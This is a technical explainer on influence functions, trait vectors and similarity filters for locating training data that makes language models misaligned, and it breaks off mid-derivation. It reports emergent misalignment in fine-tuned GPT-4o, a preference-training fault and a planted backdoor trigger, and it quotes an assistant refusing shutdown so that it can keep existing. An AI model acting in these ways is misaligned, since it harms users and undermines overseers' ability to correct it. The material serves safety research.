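# Influence functions and similarity filters for removing harmful training data

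## Removing training data that instils an unwanted trait

Influence functions and similarity filters are methods for finding the training examples that gave a language model an unwanted trait, such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A developer who finds those examples can delete them and retrain the model, hoping that the new model keeps the old one's abilities but lacks the trait.

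In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on synthetic health questions paired with incorrect answers. The resulting model gave malicious or unethical answers across 44 test questions, most of them on other subjects. Training on wrong advice about law, personal finance or car maintenance had much the same effect. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives an example from the car-maintenance model. Asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the original GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables, while the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

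This is *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrowly harmful data. Wang and colleagues credit the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 saw it in GPT-4o after training on deliberately insecure computer code. Training on correct answers in the same subjects does not produce it, so the cause is the content of the answers rather than further training itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the weakening of refusals, a more familiar side effect of further training. A model with weakened refusals complies with harmful requests that it would once have declined, whereas an emergently misaligned model misbehaves on a much wider range of prompts, far from the subject of its training data.

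The phenomenon suits the study of filters because researchers know where the harm came from. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset by Turner and colleagues of 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and a companion set with correct answers to the same questions. Researchers can mix the two in a chosen proportion and then check whether a filter picks out the harmful answers.

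Developers can also correct a model with further training instead of deleting data. Wang and colleagues found that training an emergently misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes much of the rapid recovery in its own experiments to differences in the length of the training answers. Corrective training also leaves the harmful examples in the dataset, where they can affect the next model trained on it.

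### How training changes a model

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights, to turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They can then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, to turn a general text predictor into an assistant or teach it a particular task.

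In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), each example has a prompt and one answer, and the model learns to make that answer more probable. In *preference training*, each example has a prompt and two answers, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected, and the model learns to favour the accepted one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). A preference example can be harmful because of which answer is marked as accepted. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found pairs in the preference data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in which the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it.

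Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the tokens of the training answer. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly on its own. The training program moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, then repeats this with the next batch of examples. An example's gradient therefore describes how training on it would change the model.

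A model's *activations* describe its internal state while it processes a text. They are lists of numbers, one for every token, which each of the model's stacked *layers* transforms and passes to the next. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable properties of the text or of the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they call a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models reduced misalignment.

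Most of the experiments fine-tune with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small additions called adapters. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the length of their shorter side. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank 32 has about 1.6 per cent as many parameters as the matrix. Training so few parameters makes it practical to train a model dozens of times. It also shortens the gradients that some filters need, because they cover only the adapter's parameters.

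### Three questions about a training example

Someone cleaning a dataset may want to find the examples that look harmful, the examples that cause the trait, or the harmful examples that cause most of it, and these can be different sets of examples.

Reading training examples shows which ones look harmful. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses data that includes a reply to a person with diabetes, presenting skipping every third insulin dose as a chance for the pancreas to recover. Anyone could flag this reply without access to the model. Another of the paper's datasets consists partly of school mathematics problems with faulty working. In one, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer doubles the 48 instead of halving it. This looks like an innocent mistake, yet the dataset is one of four that the researchers used to make a model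 more "evil". Finding out whether the faulty sums cause the trait requires examining their effect on the model.

Ranking harmful examples against each other is even harder. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on career advice that was wrong in every case. Some of it was absurd, such as telling a job-seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Some was merely unhelpful, such as recommending a beginners' course to an engineer who had asked for an advanced one. A detector that sorts advice into good and bad would label both as bad, though they may not contribute equally to the model's misalignment.

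Three families of method address these questions:

- An *influence estimate* uses gradients to predict how giving one training example more or less weight would change a chosen behaviour of the model.
- A *similarity filter* scores an example by how well its activations match a *trait vector*, a direction in the activations that stands for the trait.
- A *text-based filter* is a classifier or a language model that reads each example and scores it without looking inside the trained model.

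Only influence functions try to estimate directly how training examples affect the unwanted trait. Similarity filters may still work better in practice, because influence estimates can be wrong and how harmful an example looks can be a good guide to its effect. Researchers compare the methods by changing the training data and retraining the model.

### The removal test

The usual experiment is a *removal test*. Its details vary between studies, but it runs as follows:

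1. Fine-tune the model on the full dataset and measure the trait.
2. Score every training example with the method under test, and rank the examples by score.
3. Delete a fixed share from the top of the ranking, often between 5 and 25 per cent.
4. Go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and train it on the remaining examples with the same settings.
5. Measure the trait again, and compare the result with that of *random removal*, in which the same number of examples is deleted at random.

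A filter needs to be compared with random removal, because shrinking a dataset can weaken a trait whichever examples are removed. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the full mixture gave misaligned answers 18.72 per cent of the time, and one trained after half the examples were deleted at random did so 13.94 per cent of the time. A filter that lowered the rate to 14 per cent would therefore have done no better than random removal, but it would have looked useful if compared only with the full dataset.

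The baseline also shows how much results vary between training runs. Xiao and Aranguri's model gave harmful responses 7.63 per cent of the time before any deletion. Randomly deleting 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 preference pairs gave rates of 6.78, 8.18 and 6.67 per cent, with no trend. Their error margins cover differences between test prompts but not between training runs, so a gap of a percentage point between two of their models is weak evidence. Paulo and colleagues addressed this by training twelve models for each condition, using four random starting points for the adapter and three orders of the data. They also repeated some of the remaining examples so that every model received the same number of training steps, which made almost no difference to the results. Removing examples ranked by length alone had little effect, so answer length is less likely to explain their filters' results.

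Even a correct ranking can fail a removal test if the dataset is redundant. If a thousand examples each suffice to teach the trait, deleting the worst two hundred leaves eight hundred that still teach it. Some studies therefore also train a model on only the top-ranked examples. If a small top-ranked set induces the trait more strongly than a random set of equal size, the ranking is better than chance at identifying examples that teach the trait, whether or not deleting that set would remove it. Kowal and colleagues ran this test, as did Paulo and colleagues, who also split the whole ranking into tenths and trained a separate model on each to test whether the scores ordered the middle of the dataset correctly.

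A developer who wants a model without the trait needs to know what happens when the top-ranked examples are removed from the training data. If training on those examples produces the trait, they can cause it, but that is little evidence of how much data must be removed before the trait disappears.

### Trait scores and judge models

Every removal test depends on a *trait score*, a measure of how strongly or how often the model shows the trait. Researchers ask the model a fixed set of questions, and another language model, the *judge*, rates the answers against written instructions. Some questions give the model an opportunity to show the trait without asking for it, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Others describe an emergency in which bad advice would do harm.

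| Study | Judge | Test material | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 44 prompts | Share of answers that the judge rates as misaligned |
| Paulo and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B | 44 questions, 10 answers to each | Share of answers with an alignment rating below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9 |
| Xiao and Aranguri | GPT-5-mini | 120 prompts, 100 answers to each | Share of answers with a harm rating above 50 out of 100 |
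| Kowal and colleagues | A model reached through OpenAI's interface | Questions for each trait | Rating from 0 to 100 |
| Rosser and Lee, ordinary assistant behaviours | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 questions for each behaviour | Rating against a rubric for that behaviour |

These numbers measure different things. An average rating of 5 out of 100 could come from a model that is slightly unpleasant in every answer or from one that is vicious in one answer out of twenty, while a threshold counts only the vicious answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate of emergent misalignment changed substantially when the same answers were re-scored with different judges or thresholds. Comparing filters within one study, with one judge, is safer than comparing trait scores across studies.

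Judges agree reasonably well with people on clear cases. Xiao and Aranguri had a human annotator label 500 responses, half of which the judge had called harmful. The annotator and the judge agreed on 90.6 per cent of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (which measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect). Paulo and colleagues compared their judge with a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the two models' ratings had a correlation of about 0.9.

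A retrained model may also get a low trait score because it works badly, since incoherent answers are seldom malicious. Wang and colleagues therefore discard incoherent answers and sample new ones, and Xiao and Aranguri test each retrained model on mathematics and instruction-following as well as on harm. In Rosser and Lee's work, one filter seemed to have removed a behaviour, but closer inspection suggested that the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

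### Precision, recall and AUC

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some studies also check a filter against known labels. When a dataset combines a harmful source and a harmless one, each example is labelled by its source. *Precision* is the share of the deleted examples that are harmful. *Recall* is the share of all the harmful examples that the filter deletes. Rosser and Lee deleted 6,000 examples from a mixture that contained 6,000 harmful ones, so the two measures are equal. When they chose the examples with an influence estimate, 4,249 of them were harmful, which gives 70.8 per cent for both measures.

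Precision and recall depend on how much data the filter removes, whereas *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the whole ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A filter that scores examples at random has an AUC of about 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful example above every harmless one has an AUC of 1.

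None of the three measures accounts for how much each example contributes to the trait. A filter with an AUC of 1 can still rank the harmful examples in any order among themselves, and when only some of them can be deleted, that order determines how much of the trait remains. Paulo and colleagues saw this in a dataset that was half good advice and half bad. WildGuard, a text-based classifier of harmful content, had an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for an influence estimate, yet deleting the top-ranked fifth of the data left slightly less misalignment when the influence estimate did the ranking. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, a filter based on activations found 67.6 per cent of the harmful examples, fewer than the 70.8 per cent found by the influence estimate, but it cut the rate of misaligned answers to 6.14 per cent, compared with 12.15 per cent for the influence estimate.

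Kowal and colleagues suggest that such gaps arise because harmfulness is a matter of degree, and some examples labelled harmful produce a higher trait score than others. Labels are still useful for catching a filter that finds nothing, and using them requires no retraining. But when labels disagree with a well-controlled removal test, the test is the better guide because it measures the trait the developer wants to remove.

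## How influence estimates are computed

An influence estimate approximates the result of a removal test without retraining the model. The classical version, the influence function, comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel used it in 1974 to describe how far a single observation can shift a statistical estimate. Statisticians then applied related measures to regression models, often with a few dozen observations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique to neural networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work was an image model with 300 million parameters.

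### Giving one example more weight

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on a training example z when the model's parameters are θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss over all n training examples. Suppose training has found the parameters θ₀ that minimize R. The gradient of R is zero at θ₀, since otherwise a small step would reduce R further.

Now give z a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The best parameters shift to a new point, θ(ε), at which the gradient of the new objective is zero:

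∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The left side stays at zero as ε changes, so its derivative with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 this gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of R. It records how the slope in each parameter changes as any other parameter moves, which is what "curvature" means here. Solving the equation gives the rate at which the parameters move as z gains weight:

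dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

A developer cares about the model's behaviour more than its parameters. Let f(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour in the query, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate

df/dε = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

This is the influence of z on f. Deleting z removes its weight of 1/n, so the predicted change in f is −1/n times the influence.

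The first factor, ∇f(θ₀), is the query gradient. It shows which parameter changes would strengthen or weaken the behaviour. The last factor, ∇L(z, θ₀), is the training gradient. It is close to zero for examples the model already predicts well, so they have little influence, while badly predicted examples can have a lot.

The inverse Hessian connects the two. Extra weight on z pushes the parameters away from θ₀, and the rest of the training data pulls them back, which Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. In a direction of high curvature, even a small move sharply increases the loss on the other examples, so the parameters move much less than they do in a direction of low curvature.

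Leaving out the inverse Hessian can change which examples look helpful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative, so no two images can have a negative dot product. With the inverse Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to make the test image harder to recognise.

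The formula has a minus sign because training moves parameters against the gradient of the loss. If f is the log-probability of a harmful answer, as in Grosse and colleagues' work, a positive influence means z makes the answer more likely. If f is the loss on that answer, as in Koh and Liang's, the same example has a negative influence, because a lower loss means a higher probability. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) reverses the sign of the loss version, so a positive score again marks an example whose removal should make the model less confident in its prediction. A developer who confused these conventions would delete the examples that suppress the harmful trait.

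### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, because the gradient of R has to be zero at θ₀. It also assumes that the Hessian has an inverse. Koh and Liang guarantee this by requiring the loss to be strictly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. The derivation also assumes that the change in weight is small, because the influence is the slope at ε = 0 and the prediction extends it in a straight line.

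Koh and Liang checked the formula on a model that meets the first two conditions, a logistic regression classifier for handwritten digits with 55,000 training images. They chose the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

A removal test makes a much larger change than deleting one image. The straight-line prediction for a group of examples adds up their separate influences and ignores any interaction between them. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, note that removing a group can change the best parameters substantially, which makes the straight-line approximation less accurate. They add a second-order term that brings the predictions closer to the results of retraining for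 linear models.

### An example with two parameters

A two-parameter model illustrates how the inverse Hessian affects the ranking of training examples. Suppose the training loss has curvature 10 in the first parameter and 0.1 in the second, with no interaction between them. The query is a harmful answer whose loss has gradient (1, 1), so that loss is equally sensitive to both parameters. Training example A has gradient (1, 0), and example B has gradient (0, 0.5).

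The plain dot product of each training gradient with the query gradient is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, which ranks A first. The inverse Hessian divides each component by its curvature before the dot product is taken. A's score becomes 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 and B's becomes 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, so B now ranks first with a score 50 times A's.

B's gradient is only half as large as A's, but it points in a direction where changing the model's parameters barely raises the loss on the other training data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, deleting B should raise the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.005, compared with about 0.0001 for A.

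B's large score depends on dividing by a very small number, so a slight error in that curvature would change it a great deal. *Damping* limits this by adding a constant to every curvature before the division. With damping of 1, the curvatures become 11 and 1.1:

| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 0.5 | A, by 2 times |
| Inverse Hessian | 0.1 | 5 | B, by 50 times |
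| Inverse Hessian with damping of 1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | B, by 5 times |

More damping shrinks B's lead further. The two examples tie at a damping of 9.8, and above that A ranks first again. With very heavy damping, differences in curvature hardly matter, and the ranking matches the dot product's. The amount of damping therefore affects which examples a filter deletes.

### EK-FAC and damping in language models

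The Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute or store. A single square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million parameters, and its Hessian has an entry for every pair of them, or about 280 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building the full Hessian by using an iterative method that needs only its product with a vector. Accurate results can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

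Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, which Thomas George and colleagues had published in 2018. It approximates the curvature once for each trained model, in a form that is easy to invert:

1. Treat each layer separately, ignoring curvature that links parameters in different layers.
2. Run examples through the model and record the activations entering each weight matrix and the gradients at its outputs. For a single token, the gradient of the whole matrix is the product of these two lists of numbers.
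3. Build one table of average products among the input activations and another among the output gradients. Together the two small tables stand in for the layer's huge curvature table, on the assumption that activations and output gradients vary independently.
4. Find the eigenvectors of each small table. Combining them gives a new set of directions in parameter space, chosen so that the approximate curvature has no interaction between one direction and another.
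5. Measure the average squared gradient along each new direction and use that as its curvature. This is the eigenvalue correction, and it replaces the cruder values that the two small tables would give.

After the last step, the layer has one curvature for each direction, as in the two-parameter example. For the 4,096-row matrix, EK-FAC stores two tables of eigenvectors and one of curvatures, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Together they hold about 50 million numbers, three times as many as the matrix has parameters.

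To score a dataset, the program expresses the query gradient in the new directions, divides each component by its curvature plus the damping, and converts the result back. It then takes the dot product of the adjusted gradient with each training example's gradient. The program does the computationally intensive correction once per query instead of once per training example.

A model with billions of parameters usually has directions in which the training loss is flat, and dividing by a curvature of zero is impossible. A model that has not finished training can also have directions of negative curvature, which would reverse the sign of a score. EK-FAC avoids negative curvatures by approximating the *Gauss-Newton Hessian*, a version of the Hessian that treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near θ₀ and can never have negative curvature. Damping then makes every curvature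 greater than zero.

These changes also alter what the estimate means. The classical formula describes the new minimum after an example gains weight. Grosse and colleagues interpret the damped version as describing how the parameters would respond if training with the extra weight also penalized moving far from the current parameters or changing the model's current outputs.

Researchers must choose the damping and which parameters to include. Grosse and colleagues used only the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of a language model's parameters. Kowal and colleagues used the attention layers, which gave them similar results with less memory. They measured the curvature on 5,000 training examples and set the damping to 0.001.

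### Estimates that leave out the Hessian

TracIn estimates influence from the steps of training instead of the final model. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, reason that if each training step uses one example, that example causes any change in the loss on the query during that step. Adding up the changes over all the steps that used z gives z's total contribution.

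A gradient step on a training example z changes the parameters by −η ∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on the query q falls by about η times the dot product of the loss gradients for z and q. A positive dot product therefore means that training on z makes q more likely. In a test on a small digit classifier, the approximate and actual changes in loss per step had a correlation of 0.978.

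Following every step would mean replaying the whole training run with the query in hand. The practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, and adds up the dot products at each one:

TracIn(z, q) ≈ Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ)

Here θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate around that time. The formula needs no Hessian and does not assume that training has reached a minimum, but it assumes small steps. Its derivation starts from plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call unrealistic in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Pruthi and colleagues extend the formula to batches by dividing each step's effect among the examples in the batch.

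TracIn and influence functions also measure different things. In a redundant dataset, such as one with two copies of a harmful example, deleting one copy may change almost nothing. TracIn still scores both copies by the change they produced during training. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it does help someone who wants to find every copy. But a high TracIn score is then a poor guide to the effect of deleting just one copy.

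*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted TracIn to fine-tuning language models. LESS was designed to choose data that teaches a desired skill, so it keeps the highest-scoring examples, whereas a filter for harmful data would delete them. LESS changes TracIn's calculation in three ways.

The first change accounts for the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales each component of the gradient using running averages from earlier steps. LESS therefore compares the query gradient with the update Adam would make for an example, rather than with the example's raw gradient. The running averages come from a training run, so LESS first trains the model briefly on a random 5 per cent of the data.

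LESS also replaces the dot product with *cosine similarity*, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so measures only how well their directions agree. The loss on an answer is averaged over its tokens, and short answers tend to have larger gradients than long ones. Xia and colleagues found that selecting data by dot product therefore favoured short training examples and produced a markedly worse selection. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites a related problem, in which a few outliers with very large gradients receive inflated scores.

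Cosine similarity also discards real differences in how strongly examples affect the model. In the two-parameter example, A and B both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the query, so the method ranks them equally.

The third change makes the gradients small enough to store. LESS computes them only for LoRA adapters and then applies a *random projection*, which reduces each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Each number is a sum of all the gradient's components, with plus or minus signs that are chosen at random once and reused for every gradient. Gradients that point in similar directions produce similar sums, so the projection roughly preserves dot products. LESS can store the shortened gradients once and compare them with any number of later queries.

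Alongside EK-FAC, Paulo and colleagues use a simpler method, the cosine similarity between the query gradient and each training gradient at the last checkpoint. They first randomly project the adapter gradients in each part of the model to 256 dimensions. Pruthi and colleagues warned that using only the last checkpoint could give noisy scores, because gradients become tiny once training has converged. In their digit classifier, scores from a checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full calculation than scores from the last one. The warning may matter less for Paulo and colleagues' models, which saw each training example only once.

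### Building the query

These methods all need a query gradient, so they must represent the behaviour as a number. The simplest choice is the log-probability of one text. Grosse and colleagues, for example, used an exchange in which a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would prefer to continue existing.

For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts all shared short strings of tokens with this query but had little or no connection to its meaning. One described Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing" under their own authority. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Many of the removal experiments use models between these two sizes, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

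When the query is a single text, influence estimates favour training examples that share its wording. The query's gradient is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities, and this sum doesn't distinguish the few tokens that express the trait from those that name the subject or complete a sentence. A training example that uses the same words in similar contexts can therefore score highly without showing the trait. An example that shows the trait in different words matches the query only in the parameter changes that make both texts more likely.

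Kowal and colleagues saw this in a model they fine-tuned on extreme opinions. Their query was an answer that recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. When they grouped the training data by topic, the influence function gave the highest scores to topics such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

For their influence functions, Kowal and colleagues average the gradients of the fine-tuned model's worst-rated answers to the test questions. Averaging over several texts should weaken the effect of incidental words, but in their removal tests, using the five worst answers instead of the single worst made little difference. An average also keeps whatever all the bad answers have in common, including features that good answers share, such as being written in English or offering advice.

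Contrasting good and bad answers can cancel the features they share. Paulo and colleagues start from the judge's alignment ratings of the misaligned model's answers. They weight each answer's gradient by its rating minus the average rating for the same question. If four answers had ratings of 1, 2, 8 and 9, the average would be 5 and the weights would be −4, −3, 3 and 4. Because the weights add up to zero, anything that appears equally in all four gradients cancels out. A question whose answers all have the same rating contributes nothing.

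This query uses the same 44 questions that later measure the trait, so it might find examples that matter for those questions and not for misalignment in general. Paulo and colleagues rebuilt the query from half of the questions and got similar results on the full set, though the full set included that half. They also built queries from one type of question, such as everyday advice, and these worked reasonably well for the other types. This is better evidence that the scores reflect a general trait.

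Even a contrast query depends on the wording of particular answers. Concept Influence keeps the inverse Hessian but uses the activation of a trait vector as its query instead of the probability of a text.

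## How similarity filters work and when they approximate influence

Similarity filters take much less compute than influence functions because they need no gradients or curvature. Kowal and colleagues claim that two of these filters approximate Concept Influence. If they are right, those filters' scores estimate each example's effect on the model. Otherwise, the scores describe only the example itself, and filtering by them works only to the extent that trait-like activations correlate with harmful effects.

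### Extracting a trait vector

The best-known trait vectors are *persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Others have since reused the recipe. *BILLY* (2025) applies it to professional outlooks, such as an environmentalist's, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a similar procedure for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. In outline:

1. Write instructions that ask the model to show the trait, and others that ask for its opposite or for ordinary behaviour. *BILLY* has five instructions for each persona and contrasts them with a neutral one.
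2. Put the same questions to the model under both kinds of instruction. *BILLY* uses 20 questions.
3. Have a judge rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and drop the pairs in which the instructions did not work. *Persona Vectors in Games* keeps a pair only if one answer scores at least 50 and the other below 50.
4. Feed each answer back through the model and average the activations at a given layer over the answer's tokens.
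5. Subtract the average for the answers without the trait from the average for the answers with it.

Averaging over tokens reflects the idea, described in *SYNC* (2026), that a whole response carries a persona, rather than any single token. The subtraction cancels most of what the two answers share. For example, two replies to a question about a noisy neighbour will both mention the neighbour and give advice. But the subtraction keeps every consistent difference, including unwanted ones. If the malicious replies are also shorter and blunter, the vector will partly represent brevity and bluntness.

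Researchers can check a vector by adding it to the activations while the model writes, which is called *steering*, and seeing whether the trait appears. Xiao and Aranguri did this for a fault in OLMo 2. After preference training, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". From 8,000 machine-written prompts, they kept 150 that drew harmful answers only from the preference-trained model, and only with the added instruction. Their trait vector is the average difference between the activations of harmful and harmless answers to these prompts.

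They then added this vector, multiplied by two, at layer 20 of the model from before preference training. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 29 per cent on requests with an added instruction, and hardly changed on requests without one. The vector therefore captures this fault better than it captures harmfulness in general. They also used steering to choose the layer, and layers 19 and 20 worked best out of layers 16 to 26.

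A trait vector can also come from a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that multiplies each component of an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights so that the total separates answers with the trait from answers without it. The weights then serve as the vector.

A probe and a difference of averages can point in different directions. Suppose the two groups of answers differ by 2 in one component, where individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 2, and by 1 in another, where the standard deviation is only 0.1. The difference of averages is (2, 1), which gives the first component twice the weight of the second. A probe puts nearly all its weight on the second, because that component separates the groups far more reliably. The probe is therefore better at detecting answers like the ones it was trained on, but it may be worse on other answers if the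 second component reflects something incidental, such as a stock phrase.

*SYNC* instead describes fitting the vector with the objective used in direct preference optimization, which requires a training pass for each persona. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses many personas and subtracts the mean vector of the honest ones from that of the deceptive ones. Kowal and colleagues also use directions from a *sparse autoencoder*. This network learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and people can interpret many of the directions in it.

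### Scoring examples with the vector

Let v be the trait vector and a(x, y) the average activation over the tokens of answer y to prompt x, at the same layer as v. The vector filter is a dot product:

vector filter = v · a(x, y)

Projection difference also needs y′, the answer that the model itself gives to the prompt before fine-tuning:

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The two can rank examples in opposite orders. Take a trait vector of (1, 0), so that only the first component of an activation counts:

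| Example | Activation of training answer | Activation of model's own answer | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (2.8, 0) | 3 | 0.2 |
| B | (1.5, 2) | (−0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The vector filter ranks A first, and projection difference ranks B first. Example A might be a request for a villain's speech in a play. The training answer is very malicious, but the model's own answer would be almost as malicious, so training on A would change the model little in that direction. Example B might be an ordinary request for advice. Its training answer is only half as malicious as A's, but the model's own answer leans slightly away from malice, so the model has to move a long way along the trait vector to imitate the training answer. On this reasoning, the model would learn more of the trait from B.

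Kowal and colleagues also warn that the vector filter can score an example highly for resembling what the model already produces, in which case fine-tuning on the example would change little.

The correction also has drawbacks. The model has to generate an answer to every prompt in the dataset, and each answer is sampled at random. If the model answered A's prompt again and the new answer had a first component of 2.2 instead of 2.8, A's projection difference would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 even though the example hadn't changed. When the model's answers have similar projections on every prompt, subtracting them adds noise and hardly changes the ranking.

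Preference data comes with a comparison built in. Xiao and Aranguri describe each pair by the difference between its accepted answer y⁺ and its rejected answer y⁻:

pair vector = a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)

They describe the unwanted behaviour in the same way. For a prompt p that the model answered with r₀ before preference training and with r₁ afterwards:

behaviour-change vector = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀)

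All four activations come from the earlier model. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the behaviour-change vector, averaged over the 150 prompts. Computing the activations of r₁ with the later model instead gave a similar vector that steered less well, raising harmful answers to 19 per cent.

Similarity filters assume that a pair whose vector lines up with the behaviour change pushed the model that way in training. But the vector doesn't reflect how much the model still had to learn. In direct preference optimization, the gradient shrinks once the model clearly favours the accepted answer, while the pair vector stays the same. Projection difference also calls for the model's own answer, and OLMo 2's rejected answers are a poor substitute because they come from a pool of 20 language models.

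Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the difference. Pairs with vectors (2, 1) and (0.02, 0.01) get the same score, although the answers in the second pair are almost identical. Xiao and Aranguri also tried scoring each pair by its best match among the 150 separate vectors, which favours pairs that closely resemble one type of prompt.

### Concept Influence

The query in Concept Influence is the activation of the trait vector on a text q:

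f(θ) = v · a(q, θ)

The influence of a training example z is then

I(z) = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

A positive value predicts that giving z more weight would raise the trait's activation on q. The method still needs a text q, and Kowal and colleagues use the same worst-rated answers as for their classical influence functions. But the target is now always v, and the wording of q matters only because it affects how each parameter changes the activation.

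The difference shows in the query about violent revenge. The classical influence function had favoured topics such as tax relief and cookery, whereas Concept Influence, given the same text, scored training data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highest, most of it from the harmful half of the dataset. These topics are better evidence than the size of the scores. Kowal and colleagues also report that Concept Influence's top topic had a score nearly 2,000 times that of the classical method's, but the ratio means little because one score predicts a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss, which have different units.

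The vector can also represent a trait that isn't known in advance. In a small test, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without using any knowledge of the trigger, they compared the model's internal features before and after this training and used the new ones as trait vectors. Ranking the data by influence on the best set of these features separated trigger examples from ordinary ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, compared with about 0.5 for random scores.

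Concept Influence also measures harm less directly than the classical query, because training data can raise an activation on a fixed text without making harmful answers more likely. A higher activation makes such answers more likely only if the vector controls the trait, which steering tests. An activation at layer 20 cannot depend on later layers, so the method also does not account for changes that training makes to their parameters.

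### Reducing Concept Influence to a similarity filter

In a summary of the work for FAR.AI, the research organisation where several of them work, Kowal and colleagues say that projection difference and the vector filter are "actually first-order approximations" of Concept Influence. Their derivation starts with two applications of the chain rule. Let J_q be the table of derivatives of the activation on q with respect to every parameter, J_z the same table for the training example, and g the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Then

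∇f = J_qᵀ v and ∇L = J_zᵀ g

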